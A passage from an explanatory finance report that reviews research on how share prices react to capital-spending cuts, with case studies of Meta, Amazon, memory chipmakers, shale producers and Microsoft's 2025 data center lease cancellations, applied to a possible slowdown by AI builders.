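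They wanted to know whether Jensen's theory explains the exceptions. To gauge how good a company's new projects were, they used Tobin's q, as most researchers in this field do. It is the market value of a company divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If investors value a company at much more than its assets would cost, they presumably expect its new investments to be profitable. A company with a low q and plenty of cash is the kind Jensen thought would waste money, so its shareholders should welcome a cut.

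| Company | After an increase | After a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Low q, low cash flow | +0.15% | −1.33% |
| Low q, high cash flow | +0.56% | +1.20% |
| High q, low cash flow | +0.15% | −0.45% |
| High q, high cash flow | +0.10% | −0.67% |

Only companies with a low q and high cash flow gained from cutting, as Jensen's theory predicts. But the published averages for the larger groups imply that only about six of the 96 cuts came from such companies. These companies also gained the most from announcing increases, the opposite of what the theory implies. When Shenoy and Vafeas controlled for size, debt and other characteristics, the link between spare cash and a better market reaction to cuts was no longer statistically significant.

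Chung, Wright and Charoenwong (1998) reported in *Investment Opportunities and Market Reaction to Capital Expenditure Decisions* that cuts lowered the share prices of companies with good investment opportunities, measured by q, and raised the prices of companies with poor opportunities. Increases had the reverse effects. Shenoy and Vafeas's figures conflict with this result for companies with poor opportunities, because low-q companies as a group lost 1.02% when they cut, nearly twice as much as high-q companies.

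Szewczyk, Tsetsekos and Zantout (1996) and Chen and Ho (1997) both found that high-q companies gained from announcing more spending, but neither found a clear reaction at low-q companies. The studies agree most about companies with good investment opportunities, whose share prices rise when they announce more spending and, in the studies that examined cuts, fall when they announce less. It is still unclear whether a company with poor opportunities can raise its share price by cutting spending.

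Brailsford and Yeoh (2004), in *Agency Problems and Capital Expenditure Announcements*, avoided having to guess what investors expected by studying Australian companies. These companies rarely publish annual budgets, so each new project comes as more of a surprise. They measured returns for 170 announcements made from July 1995 to December 1997, using individual trades in 15-minute steps. Every announcement was of new spending, so the study provides no direct evidence about cuts.

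The average reaction across the whole sample was close to zero, but it varied with the ratio of market value to book value, a simpler measure related to q. Brailsford and Yeoh found that, from five trading days before the announcement to five days after, the top quarter of companies by this ratio gained 5.5% and the bottom quarter lost 4.2%. The middle half hardly moved. The groups' prices began to diverge about two hours before the official announcement, which suggests that some traders learned of it early.

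Cash flow mattered mainly in combination with growth prospects. Companies with good prospects and high cash flow gained 3.9%, while those with poor prospects and high cash flow lost 2.0%. Companies with poor prospects and low cash flow lost almost as much, 1.8%, although that loss could be due to chance. However, a regression with further controls found an extra loss for companies with both poor prospects and high cash flow.

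If cancelling a project had the opposite effect of announcing one, shares would fall for companies in the top quarter by q, the ratio of market value to the replacement cost of assets, and rise for those in the bottom quarter. Hyperscalers would belong in the top quarter, because investors value them far above the cost of their buildings and chips. But q depends on the share price, so if investors are too optimistic about AI, q will be too high and the next data center will look like a better project than it is.

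### What happens to rivals' shares

The theory of competition predicts that customers who leave a slowing company will go to its rivals. The nearest large-sample evidence concerns companies that sped up investment. *Intra-Industry Effects of Corporate Capital Investment Announcements* (Chen, Ho and Shih, 2007) covers 250 announcements of new investment across 66 industries between 1989 and 1998: 127 capacity expansions, 29 plant modernisations and 94 budget increases. It excludes any company that had made another announcement within three days.

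For each announcement of new investment, one study combined all the listed rivals in the same narrow industry into one portfolio. Announcing companies gained 0.46% over two days, while the rival portfolios lost 0.28%. In most earlier research on news such as earnings, dividends and bankruptcies, rivals' shares had moved with the announcer's because the news concerned the whole industry. With new investment, the competitive effect outweighed this industry-wide effect.

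In 1998 prices, the average announcer gained $64 million and the average rival lost $19 million. Chen and colleagues conclude that about 30% of the gain was a transfer from rivals, but this counts the loss of only one average rival, and most of the industries had more than four rivals. Rivals together may well have lost more than the announcer gained, which would mean the investment lowered the industry's total value, consistent with the prisoner's dilemma of case A. The dollar figures are weak evidence, though, because rivals' losses were statistically significant in only eight of the 66 industries.

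Rivals lost the most in these situations:

| Situation | Rivals' return | Rivals' return in the opposite situation |
|---|---|---|
| The announcer was the first mover | −0.48% | −0.08% |
| The announcer's own price rose strongly | −0.47% | −0.09% |
| A few companies dominated the industry | −0.41% | −0.16% |
| Rivals had poor investment opportunities | −0.39% | −0.18% |
| Rivals had high debt | −0.37% | −0.20% |

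The difference between dominated and competitive industries disappeared once Chen and colleagues allowed for the other factors. The other four held up.

"First mover" here means the first company in an industry to announce one of the three categories of investment within the sample, which begins in 1989. An oil refiner that announced an expansion that year was not the first refiner ever to expand. The measure separates early announcements from later ones, and is probably a poor guide to which company had a new technology first.

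There are good reasons not to trust a forecast made by simply reversing these results. Under that forecast, a company that cut spending would lose about 0.5% and its rivals would gain about 0.3% each, with the largest gains when the company was the first in its industry to cut.

Companies' own shares fell more when they announced spending cuts than they rose when they announced increases. Measured against their usual returns, McConnell and Muscarella's industrial companies gained 1.02 points from increases and lost 1.68 from cuts. In the sample from Kansas and Cyprus, the gain was 0.21% and the loss 0.79%. Investors seem to learn something from a cut that they do not learn from an increase. If that is news about demand, rivals' shares could fall too, as they tend to after a competitor's poor earnings report.

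The findings on weak rivals are an especially poor guide to what happens when a competitor cuts investment. Companies with high debt and poor opportunities lost the most when a competitor invested, because they could not respond. They are unlikely to gain the most from a cut, because they also lack the money to build capacity for the competitor's customers. Strong rivals should benefit instead, though in the AI industry they would also need chips and power at short notice.

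The first-mover result has the same difficulty. A company that invests first may claim the best sites and customers. A company that cuts first gives its rivals an opening, but it also gives investors their first evidence that demand is weakening. Investors have largely accounted for that weakness by the time a third company cuts. So the first cut in an industry could be better or worse news for rivals than later cuts, depending on why the company made it.

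A reversal is most defensible when a company slows for a reason unrelated to sales while customers are still waiting, a case the samples do not contain. Such a slowdown carries no news about demand, which leaves mainly the competitive effect. Chen and colleagues' 0.28% would then be a rough guide to the sign of rivals' reaction but a poor guide to its size, because a new factory commits a company for decades, whereas a company that has slowed can start ordering again.

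### Returns in the years after a cut

Event studies measure the first judgement of investors, which can be wrong. Titman, Wei and Xie (2003), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, looked at what happened over the following five years. Each year they took a company's capital expenditure as a share of its sales and compared it with its own average over the previous three years:

Abnormal investment = this year's ratio ÷ average ratio of the last three years − 1

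The study scored each company by how far its spending, as a share of sales, had risen or fallen from its normal level. A company that normally spends 10% of its sales and now spends 15% scores 0.5. The study sorted an average of 1,635 companies a year into five groups by this score and tracked their returns from July 1973 to June 1996. It compared each company's returns with those of a portfolio of companies with similar size, valuation and recent performance.

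The two groups of companies that had invested least, relative to their own past, beat the two that had invested most by about 2% a year. The gap lasted for five years and then faded. Most of it came from the heavy investors, which trailed their benchmarks by 0.105% a month, while the light investors beat theirs by 0.062%. The companies that had cut back hardest did worse than those that had cut back moderately.

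Titman and colleagues think investors underestimate how much managers like to expand their companies. The gap was wider among companies with high cash flow or little debt, whose managers have the most freedom to spend, though these differences were at best marginally significant. The gap disappeared from 1984 to 1989, when hostile takeovers were common and a manager who wasted money might lose control of the company.

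Companies that invest little may instead earn higher later returns because they are riskier. When shareholders demand a high return, a company finds fewer projects worth doing, and its high later returns simply match what shareholders required. To test this explanation, Titman and colleagues looked at the three days around each quarterly earnings announcement. About 24% of the first-year gap in returns between light and heavy investors arose in those twelve days, which make up roughly 5% of the trading year. Compensation for risk should build up much more evenly, so the pattern suggests that the earnings of companies that invested heavily were disappointing the market.

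Companies that cut research and development (R&D) have done better still. *Market Valuation of Decreases in R&D Expenditures* covers 3,594 large cuts between 1975 and 2005. Each company had been spending at least 5% of its assets on R&D and cut that spending by at least 3% of assets. The average cut was 40% in dollar terms. Over the next five years, their shares beat their benchmarks by about 0.89% a month, which would compound to roughly 70%.

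A number that large deserves suspicion. It falls to 0.30% when the calculation leaves out every January, when small companies' shares have tended to do unusually well. Comparing each company with another of similar industry, profitability and R&D intensity reduces it to 0.18%, or about 2% a year, which is close to Titman and colleagues' figure for capital spending. The companies were also already in trouble. In the year before they cut, their assets had shrunk by almost 11% and their sales growth had slowed from 13% to 3%.

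The paper's explanation is that these companies had been doing too much research for their shrinking prospects. Profits did not improve afterwards, but the cost of capital fell, and the companies whose opportunities were poor or declining had the best returns. A frontier lab with growing sales is in nearly the opposite position.

Investors' reactions also depend on why a company cuts spending. Tong and Zhang (2023), in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, isolated cases in which managers cut R&D to meet a short-term earnings goal. Investors marked these companies down, especially where the shareholders were sophisticated, but less so where the company had been overinvesting. Stein's model describes this behaviour by managers, but investors can apparently detect at least some of it. They might see a safety slowdown that raised this year's profit as the same kind of cut.

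A company's stock can fall when it announces a spending cut and still earn good returns afterwards. The announcement return is the change in price when investors revise their forecasts. The later return starts from the new, lower price, and it is high if the revision went too far. Investors may be right that a cut means weak sales but overlook how much of the cancelled spending would have been wasted.

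Suppose a share falls 1.7%, from $100 to $98.30, on news of a spending cut, as in McConnell and Muscarella's sample. If it then beats its benchmark by 0.062% a month for five years, like the low-investment companies in Titman and colleagues' study, it ends up at about $102, leaving aside the benchmark's own return. A shareholder who held for the five years would be slightly ahead of the benchmark, but a manager judged on the first quarter would be judged on the fall alone.

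The example's main weakness is that it combines two different sets of companies. The event studies include only companies whose cuts reached the press. Titman and colleagues' light investors include many that never announced anything, and they note that companies tend to publicise the spending they expect investors to like. The gap is even wider for R&D. Researchers who searched for R&D announcements made between 1979 and 1985 found no pure cuts, so in most cases there was no announcement for the price to react to. Hyperscalers cannot cut as quietly because they publish their spending every quarter.

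### Do managers change course afterwards?

A slowdown by one company may not last long enough to matter if managers restore their spending when the share price falls. Jayaraman and Wu (2020) found that companies whose shares rose after they issued capex guidance tended to spend more than they had said, and those whose shares fell tended to spend less.

This finding implies that if managers treat any fall in the share price as a reason to spend less, they will respond to a bad reaction to a cut by cutting further. Bae, Biddle and Park (2020) argue in *Managerial Learning from Analyst Feedback to Voluntary Capex Guidance* that managers cannot work out what to do from the price alone.

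In their example, investors expect a company to announce spending of 90 but believe 100 would be best. The share price falls if the company announces 80 or 120, because both are further from 100 than 90 is. It rises if the company announces 95 or 105, because both are closer. So managers can't tell from the price change alone whether to spend more or less. They also need to know what investors expected and what amount investors think is best.

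Analysts can supply some of this, because they publish their own forecasts of a company's spending. Bae and colleagues studied 6,430 company-years in the United States from 2009 to 2014, and companies had given capex guidance in 39% of them. The study compared this guidance with the median forecast analysts issued afterwards. Companies tended to raise their guidance and spend more when analysts forecast more than the guidance, and to lower both when analysts forecast less. These adjustments were associated with more efficient investment and better later performance.

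Researchers can't directly observe whether managers learn from analysts. Analysts may simply be good at predicting what a company will spend, with analysts and managers responding to the same industry news. Bae and colleagues found that the link between forecasts and spending was stronger for analysts with more expertise, which makes real influence more likely but doesn't prove it. Jayaraman and Wu object that analysts try to forecast what a company will spend, which may not be the best amount.

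A company that slows investment on purpose risks having analysts keep forecasting its old path. In the study's data, companies usually closed such gaps, at least in part, by moving towards the analysts' forecasts.

### From ordinary companies to a handful of giants

If the event-study averages applied unchanged to a hyperscaler worth $2.3 trillion, a spending cut would reduce its market value by $18 billion on the Kansas and Cyprus figure and $39 billion on McConnell and Muscarella's. Either loss would worry any board, but the companies sampled differ from today's giants in several ways, some of which suggest a larger loss and others a smaller one.

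Large companies' share prices seem to react less. Among the spending increases Shenoy and Vafeas studied, a company with ten times the assets of another had a reaction about 0.9 percentage points lower, more than four times the average gain. They suggest that investors learn less from a large company's announcement because they already know the company well. Among cuts, larger companies lost less, but that difference could be due to chance. The estimate for cuts also can't reliably be extended to companies the size of Microsoft, because it would predict a gain instead of a loss. R&D cuts followed a similar pattern, with later returns of 1.73% a month in the smaller half of the companies and 0.68% in the larger half.

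Ordinary cuts were also much deeper. The average in the Kansas and Cyprus sample was 24% of the previous year's spending, while Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October 2026 was about 3% of its forecast. A smaller cut does not necessarily bring a smaller price reaction. McConnell and Muscarella found almost no relation between the size of a budget change and the size of the price move, perhaps because companies differ so much in how profitable their projects are. A small cut at a company with excellent projects could lower its share price more than a large cut would at a company with mediocre projects.

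A rule that treats last year's spending as the forecast also works badly for hyperscalers, because it would count all their 2026 plans as increases, including any that disappointed investors.

A modest slowdown also wouldn't put a hyperscaler among the light investors that did well in Titman and colleagues' study. Suppose it spent 15%, 20% and 25% of its sales on capex over three years and planned to spend 40% in the fourth. Its abnormal investment would be 1.0, meaning it planned to spend twice its three-year average. Cutting the plan by a tenth would lower that to 0.8, which is still very heavy investment. It would have to halve the plan to return to its average. The study's portfolios gave larger companies more weight, so its basic finding doesn't depend on tiny ones, and it is a warning to hyperscalers whether or not they trim their plans.

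Spending announcements without other news are also rare today. Bae and colleagues found that 72% of capex guidance came out with earnings, as hyperscalers' guidance usually does. Shenoy and Vafeas, however, excluded every announcement that came with other news.

There are also very few giant companies. If a hyperscaler's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5% on an ordinary day, as in the Larkfield example, the standard deviation over two days is about 2.1%. It would then take about 29 separate spending cuts to reliably detect an effect of 0.79%, and about seven to detect an effect of 1.68%. This assumes that the cuts are independent, which they would not be if several hyperscalers trimmed their plans in the same week of earnings reports or for the same reason.

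## Earlier cutbacks at Meta, Amazon, chipmakers and oil producers

Meta, Amazon, several large chipmakers and the American shale oil industry all held back investment at some point between 2020 and 2023, and most of their shareholders did well afterwards. These companies resemble today's AI builders more than the steelmakers and refiners in the event studies do. But none of them held back for safety reasons, and each case offers only a few dates to study, nearly all of which coincided with other news.

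### Meta

In October 2022, Meta's revenue was shrinking while it spent heavily on the metaverse, a virtual world outside its main business of advertising. Altimeter Capital, a hedge fund with a 0.1% stake, published an open letter asking Meta to cut its staff by at least 20%, halve its metaverse budget and trim capex by at least $5 billion, to $25 billion a year. Altimeter thought these cuts would double annual free cash flow to $40 billion, Deccan Herald reported.

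Two days later Meta (2022) forecast higher capex for 2023 and attributed substantially all of the growth to AI capacity. Its share price fell 24.6% the next day, while the S&P 500 fell 0.6%, according to the Associated Press's *US stock indexes end mixed as Facebook parent company slumps* (2022). Meta lowered the forecast twice over the next few months.

| Date | 2023 capex forecast | 2023 total cost forecast | Share price that day or the next |
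|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2022 | $34–39 billion | $96–101 billion | −24.6% |
| 9 November 2022 | $34–37 billion | $94–100 billion | About +5% |
| 1 February 2023 | $30–33 billion | $89–95 billion | +23.3% |

The November change came with 11,000 layoffs (SiliconANGLE, 2022). In February, Meta (2023) said it was cancelling several data center projects and moving to a cheaper design that could handle both AI and other work. It wrote off $1.3 billion on the abandoned assets. The midpoint of its capex forecast had fallen 14% since October, to $31.5 billion, but Meta had spent $32.0 billion in 2022, so investors were mostly welcoming the cancellation of an increase.

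The S&P 500 rose 1.5% on the day of Meta's February jump, according to the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 2/2/2023* (2023). If Meta's beta was 1.2, its abnormal return was about 21.5%, many times the average move in any of the event studies.

The capex cut can explain only part of Meta's gain that day, which was more than $90 billion in market value, according to the Inquirer's *Meta mojo is back as earnings surprise powers Big Tech rally* (2023). Saving $4 billion for a single year is worth $4 billion. If investors expected Meta to save that much every year forever, the saving would be worth $40 billion at a 10% discount rate, before tax and ignoring lost revenue. Cutting other costs by $5 billion a year forever would add $50 billion. Together these reach $90 billion, but only on very generous assumptions.

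Meta had also forecast more revenue than analysts expected and added $40 billion to its share buyback plan. Snap, a smaller rival, had alarmed investors two days earlier, and they were relieved that Meta's results were better. They also hoped interest rates would stop rising. Shares of Amazon, Apple and Alphabet rose too.

Over the following year, Meta did better than Altimeter had hoped. It spent $28.1 billion on capex, less than its own forecast but more than Altimeter wanted, and free cash flow reached $43.0 billion (Meta, 2024). By mid-December its shares had gained 178% for the year, the second-best performance in the S&P 500, Newsio (2023) reported. The shares had started the year very low, and even after the February jump they were still about 50% below their 2021 peak, according to *Mark Zuckerberg is living a stock market fairytale* (Patnaik, 2023).

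Meta recovered without higher ad prices. Its average price per ad fell 9% in 2023, but it showed 28% more ads, and revenue grew by $18.3 billion while total costs grew by only $0.5 billion. Part of the larger cash return to shareholders was a promise of future payments. Meta bought back $20.0 billion of shares in 2023, down from $27.9 billion in 2022, and did not announce its first regular dividend until February 2024.

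The restraint lasted about a year. In April 2024 Meta raised its capex forecast for that year to $35–40 billion (Silicon UK, *Meta Declines On Heavy AI Spending Plans, Despite Strong Q1*). Its shares fell by as much as 16% the next morning, and *Meta's stock sags under the weight of aggressive AI spending* (Wagner, 2024) also mentions a disappointing sales growth forecast.

Meta's history therefore provides weaker evidence about capex than the size of the price moves suggests. In October 2022 and April 2024, investors heard about higher spending and weak sales at the same time. In February 2023 they heard about lower spending and better sales. A shareholder who cared only about sales would have reacted in the same direction each time. (The pattern of falling after a spending increase has continued into the current boom, with Bloomberg's *Meta Shares Plunge on Rising Concern About AI Spending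 Spree* (2026) describing the latest example.)

### Amazon's warehouses

During the pandemic Amazon took 24 months to double a warehouse network it had built over 25 years. In April 2022 it said it was "no longer chasing physical or staffing capacity" (Amazon, 2022). Its free cash flow over the previous 12 months was −$18.6 billion, and Deccan Herald reported that unused warehouse and transport capacity had cost it about $2 billion in one quarter. Michael Pachter, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, asked why Amazon had not spread the expansion over 48 months, according to KSL's *Amazon's net loss prompts query*.

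Amazon's shares fell 14% the next day, although the S&P 500 also fell by more than 3%. Investors were learning how much Amazon had overbuilt, along with other news, including a quarterly loss caused by a $7.6 billion fall in the value of its stake in the electric vehicle maker Rivian.

The July announcement was closer to a spending cut. Amazon's chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, said the company was slowing its expansion plans for that year and the next to match demand. The shares rose 12% in after-hours trading, according to Fox Business's *Amazon post 2Q loss but revenue tops estimates, stock jumps*. Revenue had also beaten estimates, and sales at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had grown 33%.

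How much Amazon cut is uncertain. In September the consultancy MWPVL estimated that Amazon had closed or dropped 42 American sites and delayed another 21 (Fortune, 2022). A later MWPVL count reached 99 sites and 32.3 million square feet of ground-level space, but Amazon told Retail Dive that the list included buildings it was keeping and others it had never owned.

Olsavsky said Amazon was spending less on warehouses and transport and more on AWS, according to SupplyChainBrain. Technology infrastructure, mainly for AWS, had made up about 40% of $60 billion of investment, and Amazon expected it to make up slightly more than half of the 2022 total, according to the earnings call transcript on CapEdge. The pullback that investors welcomed therefore came while Amazon was building more data centers.

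Amazon's free cash flow rose from −$11.6 billion in 2022 to $36.8 billion in 2023, according to Post & Parcel's *Amazon celebrates “record-breaking holiday shopping season” and “robust 2023”*. Its shares fell by about half in 2022 and rose about 80% in 2023. As at Meta, most of the improvement in free cash flow came from higher operating cash flow rather than lower capital spending on warehouses.

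| Change in free cash flow, 2022 to 2023 | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Total improvement | $24.6 billion | $48.4 billion |
| From lower capex | $3.9 billion | $10.2 billion |
| From higher operating cash flow | $20.6 billion | $38.2 billion |

Lower capex accounted for about a sixth of the improvement at Meta and a fifth at Amazon. The rest came from the existing business. In its shareholder letter, Amazon reported 12% revenue growth and said that storing goods closer to customers had cut the cost of each US delivery by more than 45 cents. Some of those gains probably depended on the pullback, since managers who stop opening buildings have more time to run existing ones. But an AI company that trimmed capex without improving anything else should expect a much smaller gain.

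### Chipmakers

In October 2022, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, lowered its capex forecast for the year from $40–44 billion to $36 billion, a cut of 10–18%. It blamed short-term uncertainty. Customers were buying fewer phones and PCs, and TSMC expected some of its production lines to run below capacity into the first half of 2023.

Brokers disagreed about what the cut meant, the Taipei Times reported. An American firm thought it confirmed significant uncertainties ahead, while a Japanese firm was more impressed by TSMC's quarterly profit of $8.8 billion. We can't tell from the share price which view was right, because the United States had restricted chip exports to China less than a week before, and TSMC's shares had fallen 8% in one day as a result. Any period long enough to capture slow reactions to the capex cut would also include reactions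 to the export rules.

TSMC invested about $30 billion in 2023, less than the $34 billion one European broker had predicted, and roughly the same in 2024. It held back for longer than Meta did. This did TSMC little visible harm because few rivals could make the same chips, so customers had to wait.

Makers of memory chips have no such protection. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron produce nearly all of the world's DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and a buyer can usually replace one company's chips with another's. When demand collapsed in 2022, prices fell for all three. Micron said in September that it would cut capex by more than 30% in its next financial year, to about $8 billion, and in October SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Samsung, the largest of the three, resisted making similar cuts.

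In April 2023 Samsung reported that its quarterly profit had dropped by about 96% and said it would make a "meaningful" cut in memory production. Its shares rose about 4% that day and SK Hynix's rose about 6%. Terrible earnings at one memory maker would normally hurt the others' shares, so the joint rise suggests that investors cared more about the prospect of higher memory prices. Samsung was the last of the three large memory makers to cut, so the rise is better evidence of how investors react to a joint slowdown than to a lone one, though it resembles case C, in which a lone cut benefits both the company and its rival.

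Production cuts also take effect sooner than capex cuts. A memory maker can reduce supply within months by running its existing factories more slowly, whereas cancelling equipment reduces supply a year or more later. For a cloud company, the equivalent of a production cut would be switching off chips it already owns.

The recovery was still slow. Memory prices kept falling into the autumn, and Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won ($11 billion) in 2023. DRAM contract prices started to rise only in the last quarter. Micron's shares gained about 70% that year, but AI companies had begun buying large amounts of specialised memory, which gave investors another reason for optimism. The cuts probably brought the recovery forward, but it is unclear how much of the share price gain they explain.

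### Shale oil

For most of the 2010s, American shale producers spent more on drilling than they earned, and investors funded the growth. Many of those investors lost money and had little patience left when the pandemic caused oil demand to collapse in 2020. Producers cut drilling sharply and, as prices recovered, kept their growth low and paid out much of the cash, an approach the industry called "capital discipline". Devon Energy introduced a dividend that rose and fell with its free cash flow, and others copied it. Scott Sheffield, who ran Pioneer Natural Resources, said in February 2022 that the company would not change its growth plans even if oil reached $200 a barrel.

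Investor pressure seems to have caused listed oil producers to hold back. In March 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked oil and gas executives why these producers were showing restraint despite high prices, and 59% chose investor pressure. Privately owned producers, which faced less of it, added rigs faster. Shortages of workers and steel also slowed drilling, so not all of the restraint was voluntary.

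| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average US oil price, per barrel | $39 | $68 | $95 | $78 |
| US crude output, million barrels a day | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 12.9 |

Energy was the best-performing sector of the S&P 500 in both 2021 and 2022. In 2022 it gained almost 60% while the index lost 19%.

Most of that came from the oil price. For a producer pumping 100 million barrels a year, the price rise between 2020 and 2022 alone would have added $5.6 billion to annual revenue. That is more than five times what the producer would have saved by skipping $1 billion of drilling a year to keep its output flat. Energy shares slipped in 2023, when oil got cheaper, although the companies were still paying out plenty of cash.

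The producers' restraint may have raised the price of oil, but not by much. World output was about 100 million barrels a day. If American companies had pumped a million more barrels a day in 2022, and each 1% of extra supply lowered the price by 5%, oil would have averaged about $90 instead of $95. Most of the $56 rise since 2020 must have come from recovering demand, output limits by OPEC and its partners, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

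On the same numbers, the restraint was fragile. The extra million barrels would have raised the industry's revenue only from $1,130 million a day to about $1,164 million, because the lower price would have applied to every barrel. That is $34 per extra barrel, well below the $50 to $60 that a typical new shale well needed to break even. A small producer, whose output barely affects the price, would have earned about $95 for each extra barrel. So each company was better off drilling even though the industry as a whole was better off holding back, as in case A, the prisoner's dilemma.

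Listed producers held back anyway for a while. They had no agreement to do so, and competition law would probably have forbidden one. Many of them had the same large shareholders asking for restraint, and a chief executive who announced faster growth risked a falling share price. This unusual way out of a prisoner's dilemma depended on investors believing that growth had wasted their money. By 2023 American output had passed its earlier record.

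### Would the same thing happen to an AI company?

These companies cut back when their product was oversupplied or had stopped growing. Amazon had half-empty warehouses, Meta's revenue was shrinking, memory makers had unsold chips, and shale producers had just been through a glut. The projects they dropped would have earned little.

Large AI builders do not fit that description in 2026. Amazon expects to be short of data center capacity this year and next, even after raising its 2026 capex forecast to $220 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Executives have an interest in saying that demand exceeds capacity, but Amazon's position is still very different from its position in April 2022, when it said it had built too much.

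Shareholders in Meta and the shale companies could also see where the saved money would go. A hyperscaler could show its shareholders the same. Amazon's free cash flow is negative again, at −$7.6 billion, but cutting capex by a tenth would save $22 billion, enough to make it clearly positive if sales held up. But a frontier lab that has promised minimum payments to its cloud suppliers frees little cash by slowing down, and a neocloud's lenders have first claim on whatever it saves.

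A slowdown could also raise prices across the industry, because rented computing capacity is more like memory or oil than like Meta's advertising. If several builders held back while customers were queuing, rents would probably rise, benefiting everyone who already owned chips. But an oil producer that drills less can still sell all the oil it pumps at the world price and keep the rest for later, whereas a cloud company that turns a customer away may lose that customer's other business as well. Amazon, Microsoft and Google face this risk, which Meta did not have in 2023 because it used its data centers for its own apps and had no cloud customers.

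## Microsoft's cancelled data center leases in 2025

Microsoft gave up part of its planned data center capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, although it already had too little space to serve all its cloud customers. Rivals took over much of what it dropped. Microsoft's reasons were commercial, but its case comes closer than Meta's or Amazon's to one large AI builder holding back while the market grew. Investors learned of the cuts from analysts before the company said anything, and Microsoft's share price hardly moved.

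### The February report

*Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025) estimates that Microsoft took more than 60% of all newly leased data center capacity between January 2023 and June 2024. The report was published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers building by building. Much of the space Microsoft leased was for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025.

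On Friday 21 February 2025, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had cancelled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" with at least two developers. Megawatts (MW) measure the electric power a data center can draw, and 200 MW is roughly two large sites. Microsoft had let agreements for more than a gigawatt (1,000 MW) expire and abandoned several deals of about 100 MW each, according to Vlastelica and Purnell (2025), in *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*. It had also stopped turning preliminary agreements into leases, but the analysts could not tell whether it was delaying those deals or ending them.

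TD Cowen learned of the cancelled leases by asking developers and suppliers. Microsoft would not discuss the note, but said its plan to spend more than $80 billion in the financial year to June was on track, though it might "strategically pace or adjust our infrastructure in some areas". Its capex guidance did not change, so a researcher who looked only at guidance would have missed the event.

Microsoft's shares fell 1.9% that Friday, when the Dow Jones had its worst day of the year so far, and another 1.0% on Monday, according to Tiger Newspress' *Microsoft Reiterates Plan to Invest $80 Billion in AI*. Reuters reported that the note came out late on Friday, so Monday is the better day to measure the market's reaction. The Nasdaq fell 1.21% on Monday, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Cancels AI Data Centre Leases, Stokes Fears of Overcapacity*. If Microsoft usually moves one for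 one with the Nasdaq, its abnormal return on Monday was +0.2%.

Other companies lost much more. The figures below come from Tiger Newspress; Soni's *Microsoft data center leases slowing, analysts say, raising investor attention*; Barron's' *Constellation and Other Nuclear Stocks Live and Die on AI News Now* (2025); and Raitano and Indyk's *Europe's top AI plays extend slide, Microsoft data centre worries persist*.

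| Company | Business | Share price on 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | −1.0% |
| Oracle | Rival cloud company | +1.3% |
| Digital Realty | Data center landlord | −3.4% |
| Applied Digital | Data center developer | −15% |
| Constellation Energy | Nuclear power | −5.9% |
| Vistra | Nuclear and gas power | −5.1% |
| Siemens Energy | Power equipment | −7% |
| Schneider Electric | Electrical equipment | −4% |
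| ABB | Electrical equipment | −4.7% |
| Prysmian | Cables | −4.5% |

The losses were out of proportion to the cancelled leases. Siemens Energy's roughly 800 million shares had closed near €58 on Friday, so a 7% fall took about €3.2 billion off its value. At a rule-of-thumb cost of $10 million per megawatt, building 200 MW of data centers, without the chips, would cost about $2 billion, and Siemens Energy could have hoped for only a small part of that. Its investors must have feared that other builders would cut back as well. They were already nervous because a cheap model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek had triggered a sell-off in technology shares a month earlier.

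TD Cowen tried to calm investors in a second note on Monday. It linked the pullback to OpenAI's move towards other partners, including Oracle, and called the overall effect "net neutral" for the rented data center market. Paul Dotson, a trader at TD Securities who had not worked on the reports, told Barron's that investors were misinterpreting the news. Siemens Energy still fell another 3.5% on Tuesday, and Schneider fell 2.5%, although the whole sector was also waiting for Nvidia's results the next day.

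### A wider retreat in March and April

On 26 March, TD Cowen reported that over six months Microsoft had walked away from more than 2 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity that it had been on the way to leasing in the United States and Europe. Microsoft had also deferred or cancelled existing leases in both regions in the previous month, according to the passage quoted in Keegan's *Microsoft cancels 2 gigawatts' worth of data centers, analysts say*.

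Microsoft's shares fell 1.31% that day, DCD (2025) reported. The S&P 500 fell 1.12% and the Nasdaq 2.04%, so Microsoft's abnormal return was slightly negative against the S&P 500 and slightly positive against the Nasdaq. Nvidia fell almost 6% and Broadcom almost 5%, but Tesla, which doesn't rent out data centers, also fell 5.6%. Randewich (2025), in *US STOCKS-Wall Street ends down sharply on tariff worries*, attributed the market's fall mainly to the tariffs on imported cars that President Trump was about to announce.

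Shares of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, fell 10.9%, according to Insider Monkey's *Why Vertiv Holdings Co. (VRT) Crashed On Wednesday?*. Vertiv also had bad news specific to its business. *Vertiv Stock Slides After TD Cowen Flags Slower Data Center Equipment Purchasing* (Nair, 2025) reports that TD Cowen had found orders for leased sites slipping by a quarter or two while hyperscalers redesigned their halls to hold denser racks of chips. Barclays also lowered its price target for Vertiv. The same TD Cowen research found that total demand for data centers had risen over the year, so a supplier's shares can fall steeply on a delay even when its customers as a group plan to build more.

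In early April, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had halted talks or delayed work on data center sites in Indonesia, Britain, Australia, Illinois, North Dakota and Wisconsin. According to the report, which The Edge Malaysia carried as *Microsoft pulls back on data centres from Chicago to Jakarta*, Microsoft left negotiations over a site between London and Cambridge and another near Chicago. In North Dakota, its talks with Applied Digital dragged on until its exclusive right to negotiate expired. It also paused work on parts of a campus it owned outside Jakarta.

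A few days later, Microsoft confirmed that it was "slowing or pausing" some construction, including a $1 billion project in Ohio that it had announced less than six months before, the Associated Press (2025) reported. It said it would keep two of the three Ohio sites as farmland. This was the company's clearest statement about a specific cut, but its share price can't be used to judge how investors reacted, because Trump had announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April and the whole market was swinging by far more than one building project could explain.

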